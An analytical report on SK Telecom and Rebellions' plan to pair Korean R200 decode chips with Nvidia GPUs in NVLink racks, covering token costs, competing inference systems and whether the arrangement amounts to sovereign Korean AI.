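Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in December that the service would stay free for the public, 세계일보's *대국민 AI 서비스 명칭 ‘모두의 AI’로 통합* reports. Someone other than the user therefore has to pay for every token. Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business, wants the service to survive after government support ends, but the company has not settled on a source of revenue. For now, he wants to use fewer and cheaper tokens. A user who types "hello" does not need an advanced model, and a request that takes 100 tokens should eventually take 50 or 20, he told 서 (2026), in *[모두의 AI②] SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부*.

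The R200 will play no part in AI for All for at least the program's first year. Rebellions already has a role, but in KT's consortium. KT plans to use a cluster of Rebellions NPUs, according to 민 (2026), in *KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출시… AI 엮어 검색서 실행까지*. KT also has software called "Token Factory" that sends each question to a suitable model. KT estimates that this saves 16% to 20% of tokens.

### Selling tokens instead of chips

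At the round table after the signing, SK Telecom's chief technology officer, Jung Suk-geun, said an operator should act as an intermediary between Rebellions and the end users, because asking companies or public bodies to buy Korean NPUs, build a data center and run it themselves creates a high barrier to entry (이, 2026). He proposed that a specialist operator run GPUs and NPUs together and sell tokens through an API, which lets a customer's software send a request over the network and receive the answer.

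A company that buys an unfamiliar chip has to adapt its models, train staff, keep spare parts and accept that the maker may not survive. When customers use the chip through an API, the operator takes on all of this once for all of them. They see only the price, speed and quality of the answers. SK Telecom's users already receive call summaries generated on Rebellions chips without needing to know about the chips.

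The argument about the barrier is convincing, but the same convenience makes customers easy to lose. Developers can usually switch between APIs with small changes to a program, so SK Telecom would compete with providers worldwide. Another company could also run SK Telecom's own model, A.X K2, and charge less for it, because the model is free to download and its compressed version allows commercial use.

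An API is also a poor fit for some of the most obvious customers for sovereign AI. Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's model development, said in an interview on the company's news site that customers in defense, public administration and manufacturing, where security matters, should run the model in closed systems on their own premises and keep confidential data inside, 안 reported. Such customers still need their own hardware. A public body with less sensitive data could use the API, but a military unit would face the barrier that Jung Suk-geun described, unless SK Telecom installed and ran the machines there.

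Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, said he wanted Korea to become a "token exporter" and compared selling a million tokens to selling a liter of oil. Foreign buyers would have little reason to prefer a Korean token unless it was better or cheaper.

### What a million tokens cost

Jung Suk-geun said that economies of scale should let Korea make the cheapest tokens in the world. A simple formula shows what this would depend on:

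Cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × (H ÷ (8,760 × L) + P × E) ÷ (3,600 × T × U)

H is the price of the hardware and its building, L their lifetime in years, P the power draw in kilowatts and E the price of a kilowatt-hour. T is the number of tokens per second at full load, and U is utilization, the share of that output that customers use. There are 8,760 hours in a year and 3,600 seconds in an hour.

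At SK Telecom's estimate of 70 trillion won per gigawatt, a block of equipment that draws 1 megawatt costs 70 billion won. The estimate appears to include the computers, because SK Telecom names high-performance computing equipment and rising memory prices as reasons for the high cost. The other numbers in this example are invented for illustration: a lifetime of five years, electricity at 180 won per kilowatt-hour, 500,000 tokens per second and 50% utilization. The example also assumes that the equipment draws full power all the time.

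The hardware then costs about 1.6 million won per hour and the electricity 180,000 won. At 900 million tokens sold per hour, a million tokens cost 1,976 won, or about $1.37, including 200 won for electricity.

This estimate of a better decode chip's effect assumes that decode takes 40% of the power and 40% of the money spent on servers, and that servers account for 50 billion of the 70 billion won. In each row of the table, only the listed factors change.

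| Change | Won per million tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,976 | |
| Decode chips use half the power | 1,936 | −2% |
| The same, with the saved power used for more servers | 1,834 | −7% |
| Decode servers cost half as much | 1,722 | −13% |
| Half the power and half the cost, with the saved power used | 1,581 | −20% |
| Electricity costs a third less | 1,909 | −3% |
| Utilization rises from 50% to 70% | 1,411 | −29% |
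| Equipment lasts four years instead of five | 2,420 | +22% |

SK Telecom and Rebellions have promoted NPUs mainly for their power efficiency, which 정 wrote leads directly to competitive costs. In this example, the lower electricity bill makes little difference. Efficiency is worth more at a site with a fixed power supply because the operator can run more servers there, but the operator still has to buy them. The R200's purchase price may therefore matter more than its power draw. Electricity would matter more if hardware were much cheaper. If the whole installation cost a third as much, electricity would make up a quarter of the total.

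A decode chip does not lower the cost of prefill, increase demand for idle machines or reduce interest. If SK Telecom borrowed the 70 billion won at 8% and repaid it in equal installments over five years, the cost per million tokens would rise by 23%, more than the best chip in the table saves. A mixed system could also lower utilization, because one group of chips may be idle while the other is overloaded. With half-price decode servers, a drop in utilization from 50% to 45% would reduce the saving to only 3%.

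The formula leaves out staff, networks, software and profit, so real prices are higher. A science ministry official estimated that renting 1,000 B200 GPUs for six months costs about 40 billion won, according to 서울신문's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). That is about 9,100 won per GPU per hour. In the example, the same hour costs about 3,600 won if a B200 and its share of the installation draw 2 kilowatts.

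Changes to the model can save more money than new chips, and sooner. With prompts of 120,000 tokens, A.X K2 processes 67.7% more tokens in a given time than A.X K1, according to 안. That lowers the cost per token by 40% on the same machines. *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적* (서, 2026) reports that the 4-bit version of A.X K2 runs on four B200s instead of eight. At the ministry's rental price, the smaller setup saves about 37,000 won per hour for each copy of the model. Competitors can make similar improvements to their own models.

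In its June announcement, NVIDIA (2026) already promises the "lowest-cost tokens" from DSX, the GPU data center design that SK Telecom will use for its AI cloud. Other operators can buy the same design, so DSX alone cannot make SK Telecom cheaper than all of them. The R200 could give SK Telecom an advantage, but only if the mixed system beats the company's own GPU racks, and only until Rebellions sells the chip to others.

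A low price per token is also hard to evaluate without knowing which model produces the tokens. A small model's tokens are cheap but may be useless for a hard task, and a model that reasons at length can need ten times as many tokens as another to reach the same answer. Cost per completed task would be a better measure. Kim Ji-hoon already prefers to judge AI for All by how many tasks it completes.

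### A trial before commercial use

SK Telecom's plan to deploy R200 systems depends on the performance and stability trial that 박 and 윤 reported. The company will consider commercial use only after this trial, according to HeadTopics' *엔비디아, SK텔레콤·리벨리온과 NVLink 협力で 국산 NPU GPU 결합* (2026). HeadTopics' *엔비디아와 SK텔레콤, 국내 AI 반도체 재블리온스 협업으로 데이터센터 혁신 추진* reports the ministry's statement that the agreement covers building the system and verifying its performance.

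The condition for the R200 comes from press accounts, and no direct statement from the ministry or SK Telecom has surfaced to confirm it. But it is very likely real, because SK Telecom itself announced a nearly identical condition for the April server with Arm and Rebellions. Deployment in 2028 may therefore mean no more than a few racks on trial.

According to ZDNet Korea's *SK텔레콤 AI 서비스, 리벨리온 AI 반도체로 구동* (2025), SK Telecom was testing ATOM, Rebellions' first data-center chip, in four services in June 2025: call summaries, spam filtering, a financial assistant and a tool that reads animal X-rays. If the results were good, it aimed to use the stronger ATOM-Max commercially that year. Call summaries went live on ATOM-Max that December. Spam filtering may also have gone live, as the current fraud detection service. The financial assistant and the X-ray tool were not among the four services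 running on Rebellions chips in September 2026.

An R200 rack is a much bigger change than a new card in a server, so its trial will probably take at least as long. If the first racks arrive in the second half of 2028, customers will probably not buy tokens from them before 2029.

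## Other ways to combine specialized chips with a large platform

Several systems that pair a specialized inference chip with a larger company's hardware should be running before SK Telecom has its first R200 rack. AMD is planning one in Seoul with FuriosaAI, and Rebellions has a separate project with Arm. The American startup d-Matrix is developing nearly the same kind of rack as Rebellions and is about a year ahead. Nvidia also makes its own decode chips.

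### AMD and FuriosaAI

On 4 November 2026, five days before the Nvidia memorandum, AMD announced its own memorandum with FuriosaAI and MangoBoost, which makes data processing units (DPUs). A DPU handles network traffic and moves data, which frees the other processors to calculate. AMD would contribute CPUs and GPUs, FuriosaAI its NPUs, and MangoBoost its DPUs and software.

AMD, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost made weaker commitments than those in Nvidia's press release. According to the Newspim reporter 심 (2026), they will "jointly review" ways of combining their products. They also want to build a reference system, a working example for later buyers to copy. It would use infrastructure that MangoBoost runs in Seoul and be in operation within 2027. 권 (2026), in *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축*, reports that AMD's senior vice president Keith Strier was more specific on stage and promised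 a first cluster for the spring. Both dates can be right if the machines arrive in spring and need a few months of preparation.

The companies intend to use the cluster to check whether the chips work together and how they perform on real AI tasks. They have not said whether they will split prefill and decode between the chips, or which chip would do which. They could also send each whole request to the chip that suits it best, much as SK Telecom already does with its call summaries.

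The reports do not name the NPU model either, but a system for 2027 would almost certainly use FuriosaAI's current chip, RNGD ("renegade"), because the company does not expect samples of the chip's successor until the first half of 2028. RNGD comes on an ordinary PCIe card with 48 GB of HBM3 and 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд*. The Rebel100 has three times as much memory and more than three times the bandwidth.

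With A.X K2 in 8-bit form, 16 of these cards could hold the weights and have 80 GB left, enough for the estimated caches of about 57 conversations of 32,000 tokens each. Serving a large batch of users involves nearly all the experts, so the cards would have to read almost 688 GB for each round of tokens, which takes 29 milliseconds at their combined 24 TB per second. That is fast enough for a chat service, but 57 users is few for 16 cards. The Seoul cluster will therefore probably be more informative about smaller models than about the very large ones Rebellions intends for the R200.

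AMD's plan has the advantage of using a finished NPU. FuriosaAI expects to make about 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. If the Seoul cluster opens on time, it could produce the first public measurements of a Korean NPU sharing work with an American GPU, perhaps a year or more before anyone can test an R200 rack.

The November agreement follows one that AMD and the science ministry signed in San Francisco on 23 July, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea secures partnership with AMD to advance domestic AI infrastructure*. AMD also agreed in July to set up an AI research center in Korea. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the ministry wanted to bring in Korean makers of memory, DPUs and software that distributes work among chips, so MangoBoost's part in the November agreement fits the original plan. AMD said the aim was to move Korea "beyond a single-vendor approach",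 though its statement mostly lists things the two sides "plan to explore".

The government is also funding both camps. FuriosaAI announced that Korea's National Growth Fund put $280 million into its latest $620 million round. The fund had jointly led Rebellions' round in March. This looks like a reasonable way to spread the risk, since neither combination has produced a result yet.

### A Rebellions server without GPUs

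The server that Rebellions, Arm and SK Telecom announced in April 2026 combines the RebelCard, which carries a Rebel100, with the Arm AGI CPU. It contains no GPU, and the Rebel100s do both prefill and decode. Despite its name, the Arm AGI CPU is a general-purpose server processor, the first data-center CPU that Arm has designed itself.

The drawback is slower prefill. Processing a 32,000-token prompt with A.X K2 takes about 2.1 quadrillion calculations, not counting attention. At peak speed, eight Rebel100s would need 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for eight Rubin GPUs. A single user would hardly notice the difference, but in a busy service, eight such prompts per second would use all the computing power of the Rebel100s, while the Rubin GPUs could process more than 60 per second.

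By reusing old caches, the same eight Rebel100s could handle nearly 80 prompts per second if 90% of each prompt repeats earlier text, as in the agent traffic PDD describes. An operator with mostly agent traffic might then manage without GPUs, and would avoid the handover and having to choose the right ratio of chips.

The server is also easier to install than an MGX rack because it uses air cooling. Rebellions (2026) wants to sell it to telecommunications companies and public bodies that need their own AI infrastructure, particularly in Asia. The partners planned to write the software together, down to the firmware, and to look for other customers once SK Telecom had tested the server.

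The partners' statements do not establish that SK Telecom has completed its tests or put the server into service since the demonstration in March. In July, Rebellions ran A.X K1 on a single server, which the partners had wanted to try. That run mainly tested the NPUs and the software, and would have revealed little about Arm's CPU even if the server had one. The 40 Rebel100 servers that SK Telecom ordered in November may not use Arm's CPU either, since a PCIe card can work with other companies' CPUs.

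### d-Matrix's Raptor

The closest counterpart to the Korean plan comes from d-Matrix, a California company. In September 2026, it announced that it would connect its next chip, Raptor, through NVLink Fusion and build it into MGX racks (d-Matrix, 2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs would do the prefill and Raptor would do the decode. d-Matrix expects the first racks to be available in the fourth quarter of 2027.

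d-Matrix has disclosed much more than Rebellions. Its racks will use Nvidia's Vera CPUs, BlueField-4 DPUs, ConnectX-9 network cards and Spectrum-X Ethernet, so almost everything except the decode chip comes from Nvidia. (Astera Labs, an American maker of connection chips, supplies some parts.) The partners in Seoul have not said how much of this list the R200 racks would share.

d-Matrix's Raptor is unusual in placing the computing chip directly on top of a memory chip. The connections between them can cover the whole surface and are much shorter than those for HBM, which sits beside the processor and must send all its data through the limited space along the processor's edge. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 32 GB of memory and 100 TB per second of bandwidth for each card. Wccftech lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 288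 GB and about 22 TB per second, slightly more bandwidth than the 19.2 TB per second in Hadidi's model.

Short connections also save energy. Moving one bit takes 0.37 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in Raptor and about 2.4 with HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At 100 TB per second, or 800 trillion bits, that makes

800 trillion × 0.37 picojoules ≈ 296 watts for Raptor, and 800 trillion × 2.4 picojoules = 1,920 watts for HBM4.

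No current package could supply the second amount of power and remove the heat it produces, so HBM can't simply be sped up to match. But the memory in Raptor sits under a hot processor. At 105 °C it holds its data for only 4 milliseconds instead of the usual 32, so the chip has to refresh it eight times as often. d-Matrix says its design limits the resulting loss of bandwidth to about 1.4%.

Published descriptions of the rack differ in the number of chips but give the same totals. ServeTheHome reports 72 cards per rack, while ServerNews, citing The Register, reports 144 processors of half the size, with 16 GB and about 50 TB per second each.

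| | Raptor rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2.3 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7,200 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 0.3 ms | 13 ms |

The Raptor rack has more than four times the bandwidth but only a ninth of the memory. Running an 8-bit version of A.X K2, it would have room to cache roughly 1,150 conversations of 32,000 tokens each. With a two-trillion-parameter model and the same cache size per conversation, it would have room for about 220. d-Matrix accepts this limit because it is targeting customers who will pay extra for fast answers, such as users of coding assistants and voice agents.

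At these speeds, memory may no longer limit how fast a single user gets tokens. A full rack could in theory read the 33 GB that A.X K2 needs for one token in 5 microseconds. The model's 120 expert transfers would take 240 microseconds if each had a delay of 2 microseconds, the figure invented earlier for NVLink. A chip with very fast memory therefore depends even more on the network. Nvidia gives a bandwidth of 3 TB per second for each custom processor on sixth-generation NVLink, whereas StorageReview's *d-Matrix Raptor XPUs Join NVIDIA MGX Racks Through NVLink Fusion* gives the usual 3.6. If the lower number is a limit for custom processors rather than a rounded figure, the R200 could also have a sixth less bandwidth than Nvidia's GPUs.

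d-Matrix expects a rack to give each user 988 tokens per second with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a context of a million tokens. Tom's Hardware notes that this and the other performance figures are projections from early silicon, although d-Matrix has measured the energy per bit. The company has also not said who makes its memory chip. Only three manufacturers produce advanced memory of this kind in volume, and they are devoting their capacity to HBM4. Rebellions may meet the same difficulty, since Park Sung-hyun has said that his company is working on a design with stacked memory and logic.

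#### Did Nvidia invest in d-Matrix?

The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership* reported that Nvidia "plans to invest" in d-Matrix, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. The report dates from the summer of 2026 at the latest, since on 9 July Chen (2026), in *Nvidia expands alliance strategy as AI chip ecosystem shifts toward collaboration*, cited The Information on Nvidia's work with d-Matrix. The planned investment is credible but unconfirmed, and d-Matrix did not mention an investment when it announced the collaboration in September.

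It would fit Nvidia's recent behavior. ServerNews, citing The Register, reports that Nvidia paid $3.5 billion to MediaTek and $2 billion to Marvell, two other members of the NVLink Fusion program. No comparable payment to Rebellions is known.

#### What d-Matrix can already demonstrate

d-Matrix's current chip, Corsair, already shares inference with GPUs, without NVLink. In October 2026, the company presented Squadron, a cluster of up to 1,024 Corsair accelerators connected by 400-gigabit network cards. According to ServerNews' *Эскадрон ИИ-агентов шальных*, d-Matrix ran the feed-forward step on Corsair racks and the rest of the model on GPU servers. The system produced 845 tokens per second for one user. With 64 users it produced 20,415 in total, or about 319 each.

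The figures come from d-Matrix, and the model is unnamed in the report, so they are hard to compare with other results. But the two kinds of chip exchange data at every layer for every token, so the test is further evidence that the Korean partners can transfer a cache without a special link.

For SK Telecom, Raptor is also a possible substitute for the R200. Both fit MGX racks and do the same part of the work, so an operator that has prepared its power and cooling for one could install the other. SK Telecom has a reason to wait for the R200 because it owns a stake in Rebellions, but a foreign operator has no such reason, and d-Matrix could have had a product on the market for a year by late 2028.

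### UALink and other open networks

Rebellions could also connect its chips through a network that no single company controls. The best-known standard for this is UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link). AMD, Intel, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several makers of network equipment founded the consortium behind it in 2024, largely as an alternative to NVLink. Apple and Alibaba joined its board in 2025.

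The first version of the standard, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators to read and write one another's memory directly. It defines the format of these requests, the way a chip detects and repeats a failed transfer, and the electrical signals, which it largely borrows from Ethernet. Each lane carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction. To match the 1.8 TB per second that sixth-generation NVLink provides one way, a chip would need

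1,800 GB per second ÷ 25 GB per second = 72 lanes.

So a chip that uses the standard need not have a slower network, if its designers can fit that many lanes. But the standard covers only the network, not the rack, cooling, supply chain or finished software that make up much of what Rebellions hopes to get from Nvidia.

UALink products are also at an earlier stage than NVLink, which already connects 72 GPUs in racks that customers use. AMD designed its Helios rack, also with 72 GPUs, to send UALink's requests over Ethernet switches because dedicated UALink switches were not ready when it planned the rack. Astera Labs, an important supplier whose customers include d-Matrix, is one of the companies developing UALink switches, and it also belongs to the NVLink Fusion program.

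The other option is Ethernet itself. Broadcom, the largest maker of Ethernet switch chips, has adapted its products for use inside a rack. Since 2025 it has sold the Tomahawk Ultra, a switch chip with a delay of about 250 nanoseconds. Nvidia's claim that NVLink has a third of the delay of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" may therefore not hold for Ethernet products designed for use inside a rack. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, is working on common rules for this kind of Ethernet, and Nvidia is one of the participants.

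FuriosaAI has chosen this route for its third-generation chip, which will use Broadcom's technology and Ethernet switches to connect the processors in a rack, Converge Digest reports. Korea's two leading NPU startups are thus taking opposite approaches for about the same year. FuriosaAI will depend on Broadcom instead of Nvidia, but its customers can buy Ethernet switches from several companies, while only one company sells NVLink switches.

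If Rebellions used UALink or Ethernet, it would not need Nvidia's bridge chiplet and could sell the same R200 to operators that use AMD's GPUs. It could also keep the same network for longer than Nvidia keeps a generation of NVLink. But it would have to find a partner for the rack, adapt more of the software itself, and do without the help of Nvidia's sales force, which may matter more to an unknown supplier than any technical feature.

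SK Telecom could still use such a chip with its Nvidia GPUs, since the cache will probably travel between the racks over Ethernet or InfiniBand either way. Splitting the work with Nvidia therefore doesn't technically require NVLink, and the choice to use it is mainly about speed, cost and access to customers.

### Nvidia's own decode chips

Nvidia already offers a specialized product for decode, the Groq 3 LPX rack, which has 256 LPUs. Tom's Hardware reported from the Hot Chips conference in August that the rack was in production. It is the furthest along of the systems compared here, and Nvidia lists it as part of its standard platform, alongside the Vera Rubin NVL72.

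An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor chip. ServerNews reports that one LPU has 150 TB per second of memory bandwidth, about seven times that of a Rubin GPU, but only about 500 MB of memory. A full rack of LPUs has 128 GB, less than a single Rebel100. A.X K2's weights in 8-bit form would fill almost 1,400 LPUs, or more than five racks. In 4-bit form, they would need three racks.

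Nvidia reduces the problem by splitting decode between GPUs and LPUs. The GPUs keep the caches and do the attention step, and the LPUs do the feed-forward step, which needs only the weights. This allows very fast answers, but an operator has to buy a great many chips to serve even one user of a large model. The expense is easier to justify when traffic is heavy and customers pay for speed.

Whether this competes with the R200 depends on the memory Rebellions chooses. Rebellions has promised low latency for each token, which is also the LPU's strength, but the partners also stress throughput and energy efficiency. If the R200 has a large amount of HBM, it will suit services with many users at moderate speed, such as AI for All, where 500 tokens per second would be unnecessary. Its main competitor in that market is Nvidia's ordinary GPU, which can do both stages. If the R200 uses small, very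 fast memory instead, it will compete directly with the LPX rack and Raptor, both of which should have reached customers first.

Nvidia can afford to support such competitors. When SK Telecom buys an R200 instead of an LPU, Nvidia loses that sale but still sells the GPUs for prefill and the bridge chiplets and switches for the R200 racks. Chen describes a wider change of strategy, in which Nvidia places its GPUs alongside other companies' inference chips, including those of the startup SambaNova. The risk for Rebellions is that Nvidia controls both the price of the LPU and the supply of parts for the R200. Nvidia could also adapt its Dynamo software to the LPU sooner or better than to the R200, even without intending to harm Rebellions.

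The LPU is also an exception to Nvidia's advice to other chipmakers. Nvidia says the LPU racks follow its MGX design but connect the chips with the LPUs' own links instead of NVLink. A decode chip can therefore share Nvidia's racks, power and cooling without using Nvidia's scale-up network, though this doesn't show that Nvidia would let an outside company do the same.

Groq's history is a reason for caution about chip schedules. According to SemiAnalysis, Groq designed its second-generation LPU for Samsung's SF4X process, which Rebellions uses for the Rebel100, but design problems kept the chip from becoming a product. Like Rebellions now, Groq was an established company with an earlier chip already in use. It could fall back on that chip and then on Nvidia's resources. If the R200 failed in the same way, SK Telecom could choose Raptor, the LPX rack or more GPUs, and Rebellions would have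 to persuade it to wait for another chip.

### The plans compared

The dates below are the companies' own targets, and the status is that of early December 2026.

| System | Main parts | Connection | Division of work | Status | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions R200 | Nvidia GPUs, R200 NPUs | NVLink between R200s; probably Ethernet or InfiniBand to the GPUs | GPU prefill, R200 decode | Memorandum; chip in development | 2028 |
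| AMD, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost | AMD CPUs and GPUs, FuriosaAI NPUs, MangoBoost DPUs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Memorandum; current NPU in volume production | 2027 |
| Arm, Rebellions and SK Telecom | Arm CPU, Rebel100 NPUs | PCIe cards in a server | NPUs do both stages | Chips demonstrated together; test results unpublished | None published |
| d-Matrix Raptor | Nvidia GPUs and CPUs, Raptor chips | NVLink between Raptors | GPU prefill, Raptor decode | Chip design due by the end of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
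| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Nvidia GPUs, 256 LPUs per rack | Direct links between LPUs; Spectrum-X to the GPUs | GPUs do prefill and share decode with LPUs | In production | Already reached |

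## Whether the system would make Korean AI sovereign

In the planned system, a Korean company would run a Korean model partly on Korean chips. But those chips would sit in Nvidia-designed racks and exchange data through switches that only Nvidia sells. Whether the system counts as sovereign AI depends on which of three definitions one uses.

### Three meanings of the term

In the strictest sense, a country's AI is sovereign only if the country makes every part of it itself. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) count even chip fabrication as part of "true AI sovereignty", but they don't believe any country can fully achieve it. The United States, for example, imports critical minerals for its chips.

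They also show with a simple model why a government might not want full self-sufficiency. The government chooses a degree of openness, O, between 0 (complete self-sufficiency) and 1. The benefits of openness level off as it increases, while the cost of exposure to foreign decisions rises steadily. Solving their condition for the best choice gives

O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k.

Here α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, g the size of the benefits, k how early they arrive, p the harm from exposure and λ the government's sensitivity to that harm. Closing off completely makes sense only if the first step toward openness does more harm than good. But the model treats exposure as a single number, so it doesn't distinguish between depending on one foreign supplier and depending on ten.

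A second meaning of sovereignty is control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing, safety and the adaptation of models. Parts may come from abroad as long as the country decides how to use them.

The third meaning is the freedom to change suppliers. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a literature review, uses "retained option value" for the alternatives that are still practical after a commitment. A public service that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets and retrain staff. The state can then have full legal authority over the service and still be unable to switch. By this standard, a part is a weakness only if no other supplier can replace it, whether it is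 Korean or foreign.

### What Korea calls sovereign

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon called for a "self-reliant yet open AI computing infrastructure" when he signed the memorandum with AMD in July 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. "Self-reliant" is closest to the second meaning and "open" to the third, and neither word commits Korea to making everything itself. In August he added that an AI data center takes more than racks filled with particular foreign GPUs such as Nvidia's, according to *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축(종합)* (서, 2026).

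The government is much stricter about models than about hardware. In its competition for an independent Korean model, entrants could borrow foreign designs but had to train every component themselves. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the government disqualified Naver for using image and audio components from Qwen, a model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An equally strict rule for hardware would exclude the November system, because Nvidia's GPUs would process every prompt.

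SK Telecom's own definition raises a similar problem. In April 2026 the company said it would expand sovereign AI in which a Korean language model runs on a Korean NPU (*SKT-과기부, 국산 NPU 활용 현장 점검*, 2026). Its planned server with Arm and Rebellions fits that description better than the November system, because Rebellions' chips handle both stages of inference in the planned server.

Most of Korea's AI hardware is much further from meeting any of these definitions. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). Naver was to get over 60,000, the government's program over 50,000, and Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai about 50,000 each. Nvidia described the government's share, about a fifth of the total, as "sovereign AI infrastructure".

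Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, objected to the "sovereign" label in the ZDNet Korea column *소버린AI는?...'모델'보다 '공급망'을 봐야* (2026). He wrote that securing so many GPUs during a shortage was an achievement, but that Korea had not designed or made any of them. He distinguished being a good supplier from being sovereign. Korea sells memory and transformers for other countries' data centers but buys the most expensive parts for its own.

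Other countries also rely on Nvidia. The market researcher Counterpoint examined more than 170 models from 55 countries, excluding the United States and China, and found that 92.4% used Nvidia chips for training or inference. AMD's share was 4.1%. Counterpoint described Korea as a partial exception because Motif and Upstage use AMD's chips and SK Telecom uses Rebellions' (박, 2026, *"세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?*).

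### Who controls each layer

The table covers the system as the partners describe it, with R200s and GPUs in separate racks. The third column lists the country with the most direct legal power over whoever controls each layer.

| Layer | Who controls it | Main jurisdiction | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R200 design | Rebellions | South Korea | Another NPU or a GPU |
| Manufacturing | Undisclosed, probably Samsung | South Korea | TSMC in Taiwan, after a redesign |
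| Memory | Undisclosed, probably SK hynix or Samsung | South Korea | Micron in the United States |
| Links between R200s | Nvidia | United States | None without a new chip package |
| Rack | Nvidia (design), companies such as Quanta (assembly) | United States, Taiwan | Another rack, with new trays and tests |
| GPUs | Nvidia | United States | AMD's GPUs, after software work |
| Software | Rebellions, Nvidia, open-source projects | Mixed | Available for much of it, but not for NVLink's own software |
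| Model | SK Telecom | South Korea | Other Korean models |
| Data | SK Telecom and its customers | South Korea | Customers can move their data |
| Operation | SK Telecom | South Korea | Another Korean operator |

Korea is strong in the layers at the top and bottom of the table but weak in those between. Even the Korean layers are less secure than the third column suggests. American export rules can also cover goods that foreign companies make with American software or equipment, so a broadly worded order could cover a chip that Samsung makes in Korea. Ahn also points out that Korea gets its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Netherlands and many key materials from Japan.

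Rebellions has also used American technology in its designs. In July 2025, it announced that it would build custom chips for sovereign customers on a platform from the American company Marvell that includes packaging and high-speed links (Rebellions, 2025). It is not publicly known whether the R200 uses any of this technology.

The links are the hardest of Nvidia's layers to replace. Nvidia also controls the software that sets up and manages them, as DonanımHaber's *Görünüşe göre Nvidia'nın NVLink Fusion girişimi anlatıldığı gibi değil* pointed out in 2025. The GPUs are easier to replace because they would probably send their caches over an ordinary network. SK Telecom could process prompts on AMD's GPUs instead if someone wrote the software to convert the caches.

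The model looks like the most secure layer, because SK Telecom has the weights of A.X K2 on its own machines and no foreign company can withdraw them. SK Telecom would still need GPUs to train a successor, since the partners plan the R200 only for inference. The company also uses some of Nvidia's training software. At an Nvidia event in April 2026, the SK Telecom engineer Cheon Seong-jun described two of these programs as useful, according to ZDNet Korea's *"벤치마크보다 중요한 건 실전"… AI 리더가 짚은 국내 AI 생태계 과제* (2026). Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, said at the same event that his company uses little of Nvidia's software because being confined to Nvidia's package limits independent innovation. Motif's model later scored highest of the Korean models on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests that a Korean developer can do without much of that software.

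### Park Sung-hyun's argument

Rebellions' chief executive answered the obvious objection himself at the round table after the signing. As 이 quotes him, his argument comes to this:

1. AI can be sovereign without every bolt and screw being Korean.
2. Matching Nvidia's links and racks alone would take three to four years and enormous capital.
3. Independence in core technology, together with control of data and infrastructure, is enough.
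4. Rebellions can therefore build on Nvidia's platform and still provide sovereign AI.

A year earlier, in September 2025, he had stressed the differences between the two companies. He told members of parliament that Nvidia's chips were hard to get, very expensive and power-hungry, and that this gave Korean companies an opening in inference. He also called Korea the only country with the two largest memory makers and the second-largest contract chip manufacturer, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회 간 리벨리온 "엔비디아와 다른 길…에너지 효율로 AI 주도권 잡겠다"* (2025).

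The first premise is true, but few critics dispute it. Ahn, for one, accepts parts from friendly countries but objects to which parts Korea buys. Only Nvidia makes NVLink switches, whereas dozens of companies make bolts. Park could reply that every country depends on others for something critical, and that Korea makes a critical product too, the HBM in Nvidia's GPUs. That gives Korea some leverage, but SK hynix and Samsung control it and would lose sales if they used it.

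The second premise compares Nvidia's platform with the most expensive alternative. Three to four years from November 2026 is late 2029 to late 2030, one to two years after the R200 racks are due. A government that treats AI as a matter of national security might accept that delay. FuriosaAI has also found an intermediate option with Broadcom and Ethernet. Park's best answer is that a startup needs customers soon, and two years is a full chip generation at Rebellions.

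That is a good commercial reason to join Nvidia's platform. But an independent network is unlikely to get cheaper after Rebellions has adapted its chips, software and racks to NVLink, and the alternatives may weaken in the meantime. Korean companies have invested in CXL, an open standard that lets processors share memory. *NVIDIA Dominates Beyond GPUs to Networking… The Fragmenting Domestic AI Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Kim, 2026) reports that a Korean startup developing CXL switches has moved engineers to other work as NVLink has spread.

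The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also its weakest. Rebellions would own the design of the R200, but it could not ship NVLink racks without Nvidia's bridge chiplets and switches. It is hard to call a technology independent if another company can stop its production. Park could reply that Rebellions could replace Nvidia's bridge with another communication chiplet. That would be a strong reply if Rebellions were developing such a version alongside the first, but it has not announced one. The third premise therefore holds only for running racks that SK Telecom already has, not for adding more.

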